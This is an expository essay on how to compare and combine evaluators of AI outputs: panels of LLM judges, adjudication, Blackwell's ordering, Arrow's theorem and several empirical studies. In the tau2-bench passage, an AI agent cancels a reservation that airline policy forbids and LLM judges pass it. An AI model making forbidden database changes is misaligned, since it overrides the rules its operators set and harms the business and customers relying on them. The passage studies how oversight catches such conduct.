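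Weighting votes can correct for unequal judges, but it cannot add information that their verdicts don't contain. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates as the actual panel would reach 94% on MNLI, while the actual panel reached 72%. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or by an estimate inferred from their agreement, closed at most 11% of such gaps. Shin and Sala had additional information, because the rewritten answers showed which judges were reacting to appearance. They prove that, in a simplified model, it is impossible to tell from scores alone whether judges agree because an answer is good or because it is long.

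In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate each judge's weight without human labels. Each judge compares pairs of texts, and the probability that judge k prefers text i to text j depends on (sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ, where s is a text's quality and σₖ measures how noisy the judge is. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A tends to get a large σ and therefore little weight. The method beat plain averaging on the texts they tested. But it rewards consistency, so it would rate a judge that always preferred the longer text as very reliable.

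In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human scores to train a program to predict which of ten judges would agree with experts on each text. In their tests, juries of about five to eight judges did best. Larger juries did slightly worse, and they included judges that the program expected to be unreliable on that text.

### Adjudication and majority vote

Voting combines verdicts without changing them. Judges who discuss a case can share their reasons, so one who has noticed something important can persuade the others instead of being outvoted.

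Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority voting with discussion on 1,958 photographs of retinas. Three retina specialists independently graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. They then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication. Measured against that consensus, each specialist alone caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their original grades caught 88%, and the group identified the rest only after discussion.

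The consensus served as the reference evaluator here, so discussion could not come out worse in this comparison. Even if the most senior specialist had talked the others into a mistake, their answer would have counted as correct. There is some indirect evidence in favor of the consensus. When Krause and colleagues gave their grading algorithm sharper images, its measured performance at detecting mild or worse disease improved only slightly against the majority vote, but clearly against the consensus. This would be expected if the specialists had found small signs of disease that the vote had missed. The evidence is limited because the researchers had used other adjudicated images to tune the algorithm.

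A separate group of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority differed from the consensus. In 36% of these cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. In 20%, the cause was an artifact such as dust on the lens, and in 16% it was a dispute over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. In a discussion, someone who has noticed a bulge can point to it, and someone who has seen the same speck in many photographs can explain that it is dust.

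Discussion also showed that the specialists had been applying different rules. For a related condition, some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, although the protocol specified one. The boundary between moderate and severe retinopathy was also unclear until they agreed on more precise definitions. More votes would not have fixed either problem, because the specialists could have applied their own rules perfectly and still disagreed. The shared rubric at Google probably improved agreement about patches by giving evaluators the same rules.

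### How discussion can spread errors

Discussion can make a panel less accurate, because it makes the judges' verdicts depend on one another. If three judges who are each right 70% of the time vote independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the second and third adopt the first judge's view, the panel is right only 70% of the time, but it looks more certain because it is always unanimous. Some LLM judges also move towards the opinions of others, as Mistral 7B tended to do in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

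One way to limit this is to have people discuss in small, separate groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), small groups discussed general-knowledge questions face to face, each group agreed on an answer, and the researchers pooled the groups' answers. The pooled answers were more accurate than those pooled from a large crowd who had not talked. A mistake adopted by one group cannot spread to the others, so the groups' errors remain largely independent. The researchers limit their claim to questions whose answers are easy to check and to people with no reason to vote strategically.

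Evidence on discussion among people who start with a bias is mixed. In their review, Carro and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which social influence made politically divided crowds more accurate and less polarised. They also cite work from 2023 in which the outcome depended on how strong the bias was, and small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth. Large groups may do worse because, by Condorcet's theorem, when most people share a misconception, a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong majority. Anyone who knows the answer also has more people to persuade.

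Discussion is therefore most useful when judges disagree because one has overlooked a fact, misread the evidence or applied a different definition, and when each judge records a verdict before hearing the others. It helps little when evidence is missing, since physicians reviewing a chatbot's advice, for example, cannot learn from each other what the patient left out. Discussion also cannot show who is right when two readers understand a response equally well but want different things from it. They may still reach a consensus if one gives way, but the final verdict would then hide a disagreement that their separate votes would have shown.

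## The case that no single ranking exists

People who agree on every fact about two evaluators can still disagree about which is stronger, because they want different things from an evaluator. A hospital that uses a model's advice on drug doses mainly fears that the evaluator will approve a dangerous answer. A novelist who asks a model for plot ideas loses little by reading a bad one and would rather not miss a good one. If one evaluator is better for the hospital and the other is better for the novelist, which is stronger depends on the use.

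When nobody has measured evaluators' error rates, a developer must compare them by ability, time, information and the other visible criteria. These criteria can conflict, and there may be no acceptable way to combine them into one ranking.

### Two evaluators with the same accuracy

Suppose half of a model's outputs are good. Evaluator A accepts 60% of the good outputs and none of the bad ones. Evaluator B accepts all of the good outputs and 40% of the bad ones. Both are right 80% of the time, so accuracy cannot rank one above the other.

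Suppose accepting a good output earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses c points, and rejecting an output scores nothing. A user who follows A's verdicts earns an average of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points per output. A user who follows B's earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 × c, or 0.5 − 0.2c. The two are equal when c is 1, B is better when c is smaller, and A is better when c is larger.

| Cost of accepting a bad output | A | B | Both |
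|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If c is below 0.4, someone with only A does better by ignoring its verdicts and accepting everything, and if c is above 2.5, someone with only B does better by ignoring its verdicts and rejecting everything. Neither adjustment changes which evaluator is better at any given value of c.

The last column shows the score a user can get by consulting both evaluators. Every output that both accept is good, and every output that both reject is bad. They disagree only on the 40% of outputs that B accepts and A rejects, half of which are good. The user should accept these if c is below 1, which gives B's score, and reject them if c is above 1, which gives A's. Using both therefore matches the better evaluator at every value of c.

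The two evaluators together can beat either one alone if the user has a third option. Suppose c is 1 and the user can give up 0.1 points for a full review that always finds the truth. A user with only one evaluator would send 70% of the outputs for review and earn 0.43 points, while a user with both would send only the disputed 40% and earn 0.46.

### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision if and only if a user of the first could imitate the second. Evaluator B's verdicts are a garbling of evaluator A's if someone who saw only A's verdicts could reproduce B's error rates by changing some of those verdicts at random.

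In symbols, let σ(d | s) be the probability that an evaluator gives verdict d when the true state is s (here, good or bad). Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, define σ′ as a garbling of σ if there are probabilities κ(d, d′) of changing verdict d into verdict d′ such that, for every s and d′,

σ′(d′ | s) = Σ_d κ(d, d′) σ(d | s)

The probabilities κ do not depend on s, because the person changing the verdicts has no other knowledge of whether an output is good. The value of an evaluator is what a user earns on average by choosing the best action after each verdict. If ρ(s) is the probability of each state beforehand and u(a, s) is the payoff of action a, that value is

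V(σ) = Σ_d max_a Σ_s u(a, s) σ(d | s) ρ(s)

By Blackwell's theorem, σ′ is a garbling of σ if and only if V(σ′) ≤ V(σ) for every decision problem. The Blackwell order ranks σ at least as high as σ′ exactly when this holds.

Half of the theorem is easy to see. If random changes to the first evaluator's verdicts can reproduce the second's, a user of the first can do as well as a user of the second on any decision, so having the first is never worse. Good's theorem about free evidence is a special case, since anyone can imitate having no evidence by ignoring what they have. The other half is more surprising. If no random changes to the first evaluator's verdicts can reproduce the second's, the second is better for at least one decision.

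Neither A nor B can be used to imitate the other. A rejects some good outputs along with all the bad ones, so a user of A who wanted to accept every good output, as B does, would have to accept everything. A user of B who wanted to avoid every bad output would have to reject everything, because B accepts some bad outputs along with all the good ones.

For evaluators that only accept or reject, the test compares two multipliers. As in filtering, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is good by TPR / (1 − TNR), and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR) / TNR. One evaluator ranks at least as high as another in the Blackwell order if its acceptances raise the odds at least as much and its rejections lower them at least as much. The table applies this test to A, B and the three versions of the Google patch judge.

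| Evaluator | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Rejection multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| A | no limit (always good) | 0.4 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 (always bad) |
| Google judge, revised rubric | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Google judge, draft rubric | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| Google judge, one known patch | 2.0 | 0.27 |

The judge with the revised rubric ranks above the other two versions. Error rates alone don't establish its ranking over the draft-rubric judge, which rejected slightly more of the bad patches (73% compared with 69%). But a user could do better than the draft-rubric judge by randomly rejecting 29% of the patches that the revised-rubric judge accepts. That would lower the revised-rubric judge's true positive rate to 66%, the same as the draft-rubric judge's, and raise its true negative rate to 78%, above the draft-rubric judge's 73%. With so few patches, the true rates could differ enough from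 these to change this result.

The Blackwell order cannot rank the other two Google judges against each other. The draft-rubric judge's acceptances are better evidence than the known-patch judge's, but its rejections are worse. The order is partial because it ranks one evaluator above another only if the first is at least as good for every possible set of payoffs, and neither judge is.

The theorem assumes that users know the error rates and act on them correctly. It also treats the outputs as fixed, so it does not cover a model trained against the evaluator's verdicts.

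### The same order for forecasters

Many evaluators give a probability instead of a verdict. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg applied Blackwell's idea to weather forecasters in 1982. They started from calibration, which means that it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) adapts their example of why calibration is not enough. In a place where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster says 50% every day, and another says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Both are calibrated, but the first is useless and the second is ideal.

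DeGroot and Fienberg called one forecaster sufficient for another if the first could mimic the second. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2018) describes how. The first forecaster keeps an archive of both sets of past forecasts. Each day, he looks up what the other forecast on past days when his own forecast was the same as today's, and picks one of those forecasts at random. If the results statistically match the other's record, he is sufficient for the other. This procedure is another example of garbling, and ranking forecasters by sufficiency also leaves many pairs unranked.

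When neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, Bröcker thinks it plausible that their ranking depends on the rule used to score them. For example, if A and B reported calibrated probabilities, A would assign 100% to the outputs it accepts and 29% to those it rejects, while B would assign 71% and 0%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, is 0.143 for both, but the difference between them matters to every user whose cost is not exactly 1.

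Masnadi-Shirazi argues that calibrated forecasters differ because their evidence differs. If two forecasters had the same evidence and each used all of it, they would give the same forecasts. Information would then be the only criterion that matters among ideal evaluators. Real evaluators extract different amounts of information from the same patch, so ability and time matter too.

### The informativeness gap

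Evaluators are rarely calibrated, and Blackwell's order does not cover users who take a miscalibrated forecast at face value. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, introduced the informativeness gap to deal with this. For two predictors μ and ν, it is

InfoGap[μ, ν] = the largest value of Payoff[μ] − Payoff[ν] over all decision problems

Payoff here means what users gain on average if they believe each forecast and choose the best action based on it. To keep the number finite, the payoff from any one action may differ by at most 1 between the two possible outcomes.

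The gap depends on which predictor comes first. If InfoGap[ν, μ] is zero, μ is at least as good as ν for every decision, and InfoGap[μ, ν] is the most that anyone could gain by having μ instead of ν. For calibrated predictors, this gives the same ranking as the Blackwell order. If both gaps are above zero, neither predictor is better for everyone. When A and B report the probabilities above, the gap is about 0.17 in each direction.

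Feng and colleagues illustrate the idea with rain. It rains on half of all days, so a predictor that always gives a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second predictor gives 100% before 99% of wet days and 0% before 99% of dry days. On the remaining 1% of days, it gives 49% or 51%. It rains on 51% of the days when the forecast is 49%, and on 49% of the days when the forecast is 51%. The second predictor is therefore slightly miscalibrated, but it is at least as good as the first for every decision.

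Feng and colleagues' formula gives the size of the miscalibrated forecast's advantage over the constant one. The advantage is greatest for someone who bets on rain or no rain each day, winning half a point when right and losing half a point when wrong. This person breaks even with the constant forecast but gains an average of 0.495 points with the miscalibrated one, close to the 0.5 that perfect forecasts would bring.

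An informative predictor can still do harm if it is overconfident. Suppose a third predictor forecasts only 100% or 0% and is right 90% of the time. An organiser gains 1 point by cancelling an event on a wet day and loses 19 by cancelling on a dry one, so she should cancel only if rain is at least 95% likely. If she takes forecasts of 100% at face value, she loses an average of 1 point each time she cancels. A constant forecast of 50% would have kept her from cancelling. She could also avoid the loss if she knew the predictor's record and treated 100% as 90%.

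Feng and colleagues give a different case, a predictor that forecasts 99% before every wet day and 1% before every dry one. They state that it does worse than a constant 50% for some decisions, but their own formula implies that it doesn't. Anyone whose threshold for acting is between 1% and 99% would make the right choice every day, and anyone with a more extreme threshold would act the same under either forecast. The predictor is underconfident, which is less harmful here than overconfidence.

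### Pooled verdicts lose information

Using both A and B matched the better one at every cost, but a panel that issues a single verdict cannot do this. A panel that accepts an output only when both A and B accept it gives the same verdicts as A, and one that accepts an output when either does gives the same verdicts as B. Under both rules, the user can no longer tell which outputs A and B disagreed on.

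Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Any vote, weighted average, or outcome of a debate among ideal reasoners is a function of what the members know, so each is a garbling of their combined information. Someone who had all that information and knew how to weigh it would do at least as well on every decision as someone who saw only the pooled result.

This result is consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem, which compares a panel's verdict with one member's verdict, not with everything the members know. Discussion can also still beat voting, as it did among the retina specialists, because members can share reasons that a vote leaves out. The proof covers only information that members already have, so a debate that leads someone to run a new test could add information.

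Few users can reach the limit Zhang and colleagues describe. Their practical method estimates the probability each model gives to every answer, then multiplies the models' probabilities for each answer. It beat existing voting and debate methods on six sets of multiple-choice questions. But multiplying is exact only if the models' information is independent given the true answer, and otherwise it makes the result overconfident. Kohli found strong correlations between LLM judges, which suggests that this restriction is serious.

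*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two forecasts combine exactly. The example could be about three equally common types of patient and the probability that each has a disease.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Second physician | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Simple average | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| Combined by deduction | 10% | 50% | 70% |

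Both physicians are calibrated, but the first cannot distinguish patients of types 1 and 2, and the second cannot distinguish types 2 and 3. The second physician gives type 1 a probability of 10%. The first gives types 1 and 2 an average of 30%, so type 2 must be 50%. Neither physician ranks above the other in the Blackwell order, but the combined forecast ranks above both. Simply averaging the two forecasts gives the wrong probability for all three types. This deduction requires knowing which patients each physician groups together, which a list of past scores might not show.

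### Criteria that vote in a circle

When error rates are unknown, the difficulty lies in the criteria themselves. Suppose a developer can have a patch judged by a large, medium-sized or small model (L, M or S). L can run 10 tests and has 10 minutes, M can run 40 tests and has 5 minutes, and S can run 20 tests and has 20 minutes.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | L | M | S |
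| Information | M | S | L |
| Time | S | L | M |

The developer might prefer whichever judge does better on most criteria. L beats M on ability and time, M beats S on ability and information, and S beats L on information and time. Each judge loses to another on two of the three criteria, so this rule produces no ranking.

If a developer compares the judges in pairs, the order of the comparisons determines the choice. The developer might not notice, because the choice would seem to rest on the criteria. Comparing L with M first, and then the winner with S, leads to S. Starting with M and S leads to L, and starting with S and L leads to M.

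### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule could avoid the circle. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has some other defect. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied his theorem to the choice between scientific theories by treating each criterion as a voter. A criterion such as simplicity orders the theories from best to worst, just as a voter orders candidates. The same step works for evaluators, and Arrow's four conditions then become:

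- Unrestricted domain: the rule must give an overall ranking whatever orders the criteria produce.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion puts one evaluator above another, the overall ranking must do so too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two evaluators must depend only on how each criterion orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion may settle every comparison on which it has a preference.

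Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no rule that uses only orderings can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking. A points system avoids cycles but violates independence. Suppose each criterion gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second. If ability and information both rank the judges L, M, S and time ranks them M, S, L, then L and M tie at 4 points. If time ranks them M, L, S instead, L wins by 5 points to 4. The tie is broken only because S dropped a place on time, since every criterion still ranks L and M in the same order relative to each other.

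Okasha was responding to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn thought that scientists choose theories for their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no neutral procedure combines these. Two scientists could give them different weights and both be rational. Kuhn thought that many procedures were acceptable and that there was no way to choose between them, but if Arrow's conditions apply, no procedure is acceptable.

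Okasha considers several ways to avoid the impossibility result. With only two alternatives, majority voting meets all four conditions, but scientists often compare more than two theories, as developers do with evaluators. Another option is to make one criterion a dictator and use the rest to break ties. A developer could rank judges by benchmark score and consider time only when scores were equal. But benchmark scores are noisy, and this rule would rank a judge that scored 80.1% above one that scored 80.0% and had ten times as long to work. Okasha makes the same objection to choosing theories by their fit with noisy data. Looking for a single best alternative instead of a full ranking does not help much either, because similar impossibility results hold under reasonable conditions.

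### Morreau's reply

Michael Morreau objects to the first of Arrow's conditions. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau, 2013) and a later paper, he argues that a rule for choosing theories need not handle every conceivable set of orders, because some criteria are rigid, meaning they could not have ordered the theories differently. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it is necessarily simpler, whereas a voter could have had different preferences. Arrow's original theorem does not apply once the rule can ignore these impossible orders.

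Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that some criteria are probably rigid, which he had overlooked. But he points out that Arrow's condition is stronger than the proof needs, and that an impossibility can remain even when many orders are excluded. Morreau also acknowledges that versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions still constrain the choice to some extent.

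Okasha reports that the economist John Weymark settled the case of two criteria, one rigid and one free to vary, with no ties. Some rules then meet the other three conditions, but in every group of three alternatives, a single criterion always decides the order of at least one pair. When Okasha wrote, it was still an open question whether an impossibility returns in other cases with rigid criteria.

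Morreau's argument applies only partly to evaluators. The number of parameters in a given model is fixed, but a developer can give any model more time or better tools. Even the order of evaluators by measured ability can change from one subject to another, because it depends on the test. Morreau's objection also does not remove the circle among L, M and S, because a developer could easily create that arrangement. It could still preserve the hope that some rule other than majority voting works well across all the arrangements that actually occur.

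### Fixing the decision

The simplest reply is that nobody needs an evaluator that is best for every purpose. Once the use is known, expected payoff puts all evaluators in order. If p is the share of good outputs, the payoff from following an evaluator's verdicts is

p·TPR − c(1 − p)(1 − TNR)

For a hospital with a cost of 3, A scores 0.3 and B scores −0.1, so A is stronger. This also makes the conflict among criteria less important, because ability, information and time matter only through their effect on the error rates. A developer who has measured those rates doesn't have to decide how to weigh a minute against a test.

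This reply works only if someone knows the costs, the error rates and the share of good outputs. That share can change which evaluator scores higher. With c still at 1, B scores 0.58 and A scores 0.42 when 70% of outputs are good, but B scores 0.02 and A scores 0.18 when 30% are good. A developer whose model improves may therefore need to switch from A to B, even if both evaluators' error rates stay the same.

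A single ranking also assumes that each evaluator has one use. Hospitals and novelists both use public benchmarks that depend on an evaluator's verdicts, and a ranking based on how much errors harm the average user could be wrong for both.

Knowing roughly how harmful mistakes are can be enough to rank two evaluators. If half the outputs are good, and the harm from accepting a bad one is at least as large as the benefit from accepting a good one, then A is at least as good as B, whatever the exact harm. Some economists and statisticians have developed orders that require an advantage only within a certain class of decisions and can therefore rank more pairs.

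### Using amounts instead of ranks

Ranks leave out how far apart the evaluators are. The economist Amartya Sen showed that richer information can avoid Arrow's result, and Okasha applies Sen's approach to theories. Knowing the size of the differences on each criterion is not enough without some way to compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another.

In one such case, the criteria don't need a common unit. If every criterion has a natural zero and no negative values, as time does, percentage changes are comparable across criteria. Multiplying the amounts together then gives the same ranking whether the developer measures time in minutes or seconds. Suppose L, M and S solve 80%, 60% and 40% of a set of test problems, and their other amounts are those given earlier.

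| | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability (% solved) | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Information (tests) | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Time (minutes) | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Ability × information × time | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Ability² × information × time | 640,000 | 720,000 | 640,000 |
| Ability³ × information × time | 51.2 million | 43.2 million | 25.6 million |

The circle is gone, but S comes first under the first rule, M under the second and L under the third. All three rules take the amounts into account and differ only in how much weight they give to ability. Okasha likewise concludes that, for theories, richer information avoids Arrow's problem but brings back Kuhn's, because many rules are now acceptable.

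Sometimes one rule has a principled justification. Okasha's example is Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying how probable each one was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence. Probability theory explains why to multiply these two probabilities. No comparable theory explains how to combine ability, tests and minutes. A developer could estimate the weights by measuring how much each improves verdicts, but that requires error rates for at least some evaluators.

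Critics doubt that scientists often have such comparable amounts. Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, disputes whether Sen's approach solves the problem. Okasha answers that he claimed only that it works in some cases. A related proposal, *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, replaces numbers with grades. This works only if "good" on one criterion is worth as much as "good" on another, so someone must still judge how the criteria compare.

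### Weaker orders

A developer who wants a ranking for many uses could also use a weaker standard than an advantage in every decision. In *Weighted Garbling*, Kim and Obara (2026) propose an order in which one source ranks above another if, in every decision, it adds at least some fixed fraction of the value the other adds.

In one of Kim and Obara's examples, a source often gives no information, but the information it does give is more accurate. Suppose one evaluator judges every output and is right 80% of the time. Another returns "can't tell" for a random half of the outputs and is right 90% of the time on the rest. If good and bad outputs are equally common and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the first raises a user's accuracy from 50% to 80%, while the second raises it only to 70%. But a user who needs to be 85% sure before accepting anything can use only the second, so the Blackwell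 order cannot rank them. Kim and Obara's order ranks the second evaluator higher, and in this case that evaluator always adds at least two-thirds as much value as the first.

Kim and Obara justify ranking the second evaluator higher, even though it can be a third less useful, by considering decisions in which people can wait. An employer with a long queue of applicants can keep interviewing until one looks excellent, so it matters little if many interviews reveal nothing. Kim and Obara show that sources ranked higher in their order do better in such problems when there is enough time. A developer who can easily generate more patches until the evaluator is confident about one is in a similar position, unlike a maintainer who must decide on a single patch today.

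For evaluators that only accept or reject, this order ranks the same pairs as Blackwell's. It therefore cannot rank A against B, because A's acceptances are more conclusive than B's, but its rejections are less so. Orders based on many repeated observations can rank more pairs, but they assume that the repeats are independent, and an LLM judge asked the same question many times tends to repeat its mistakes.

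Feng and colleagues provide some evidence that these disagreements are often small in practice. They had four widely used language models forecast the weather and the price of Bitcoin. In most comparisons, the informativeness gap was close to zero in one direction, so one model was at least nearly as good as the other for every decision. In the two cases they examined closely, the gap gave a clearer choice than the usual scores, which conflicted in one case and almost tied in the other. Their result covers only four models and yes-or-no events that anyone could later check, and a small gap can still matter to a user who makes the same decision thousands of times.

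## What happens when the criteria disagree

Two evaluators chosen by different criteria can disagree about the same output for three main reasons. One may have made a factual error, such as missing a bug that crashes the program. They may have different standards of quality, as when a maintainer rejects a working patch because it is hard to read and an outside developer accepts it because it works. Or they may weigh mistakes differently. Two reviewers who both think a patch is 80% likely to be safe will disagree if one accepts anything above 70% and the other requires 95%. Only a factual error makes one of the verdicts wrong, so a conflict between two criteria does not by itself show that one evaluator is weaker than the other.

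### Forbidden changes to a database

In the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can read and change a database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 of these conversations, set at an airline or a shop, and graded them in several ways. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. An LLM judge that read the transcript passed the agent, but the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, failed it.

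The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and it failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

To find out which was right, Im and a colleague each labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict, then met to settle their disagreements. They found 53 in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when it should have left it alone (a forbidden write). Im then compared LLM judges with a simple rule that uses no model and fails a conversation if the agent changed data when the task called for no change, or changed nothing when the task called for one.

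| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

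Ranked by ability, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far above a rule that cannot read. But the rule had better information than any of the judges, because it knew from the benchmark's answer key whether each task called for a change. Its perfect record on forbidden writes was also guaranteed, because Im counted a write as forbidden only if the answer key expected no change, which is what the rule checks. The result therefore shows how useful that one fact is, but it is not a fair test of the rule against the judges. The rule did much worse on the 53 other wrong decisions, missing 29. In 25 of those 29, the agent made a change the task called for but got its content or timing wrong.

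Im suggests that a company could supply the missing fact by specifying, for each type of request, whether the agent should change anything. That would work for requests that are always allowed or always forbidden. But whether an airline may cancel a reservation depends on the fare and the timing, so someone would have to apply the policy to each ticket, which is much of what the judges failed to do.

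A judge without the policy could not tell that the cancellation was forbidden, so in effect it graded how well the conversation went. The missing policy explains only part of the problem, because adding it did not help GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4.1. It did change GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts. With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct conversations as failures.

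Im concludes that the policy made Sol stricter without making it more discriminating. The multipliers used for the Blackwell order give a more mixed picture. Without the policy, Sol's acceptance multiplied the odds that a conversation was good by 2.2, and its rejection multiplied them by 0.31. With the policy, the figures were about 7 and 0.76. Sol's acceptances became better evidence and its rejections became worse, so neither version ranks above the other. (The 7 is a rough estimate, since it depends on just two wrong decisions that Sol accepted.)

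Missing information can also make a model too strict. Im used GPT-4.1-mini, which had passed nearly everything as a judge, in safeguards that checked each change before the agent made it. The safeguards received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, an order's status appeared at character 950, and the safeguard rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status.

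Eleven forbidden writes are a small sample, all the judges were OpenAI models, and one of the two annotators was Im. Even so, the judges' mistakes on forbidden writes were mostly errors of fact. The database had changed in a way the policy did not allow, and anyone could confirm this by checking the database and the policy.

### Weaker judges with better answer keys

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good information could make up for a judge's lack of ability. Six models answered 160 finance questions written for the study and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models also graded the answers, with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one a person had written or corrected. The table shows four judges' agreement with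 the analysts, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Finance questions it solved | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 36% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Every judge in the table agreed with the analysts more when given a human reference than GPT-4o did without one. Krumdick and colleagues report that even Qwen 2.5 7B could beat GPT-4o when Qwen had good references and GPT-4o had references written by a model. GPT-4o was the best solver, but once every judge had the answer, it was no longer the best judge and ranked behind both Llama and Phi-4.

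Human references helped most on questions the judge could not answer. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on the rest. A human reference raised these figures to 0.59 and 0.67. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges in maths often compared an answer with their own.

The finance questions each had one clear answer, so disagreements were mostly factual and a correct answer key could settle them. But 15 of GPT-4's original reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that relied on it would have rejected every correct answer.

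The analysts also saw the human references while marking, which probably raised their agreement with judges given the same references. An error in a reference could have misled both. Krumdick and colleagues reduced this risk by checking each finance reference at least twice.

Web search can sometimes replace an answer key. In *SAGE*, a 2025 paper on judging with search results, GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to general-knowledge questions. It judged 81% of them correct without evidence and 64% with search results. A standard measure of how closely the answers matched the reference answers gave 63%. Search therefore seems to have removed most of the leniency in the model's self-grading, though the averages could be similar even if individual verdicts were wrong.

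### Trained writers and general readers

Judgments of prose may not have right answers, as finance questions do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 28 trained writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes.

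Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or the one closer to the author's style. The trained readers were the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison.

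In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favours the AI passages and one below 1 favours the human passages. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| AI passages and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) |
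| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) |

These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. Only one passage in a pair can win, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability p, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The study's estimates fit this formula. For example, trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's style with a probability of 0.74, which gives a ratio of 8.1. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the prompted models' passages about 27% of the time. They preferred human writing by nearly three to one, whereas the paper describes preferences of six to eight to one. General readers chose the prompted models' passages about 57% of the time on quality.

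Trained readers agreed with each other far more than general readers did:

| AI passages and question | Kappa, trained readers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 0.54 | 0.26 |
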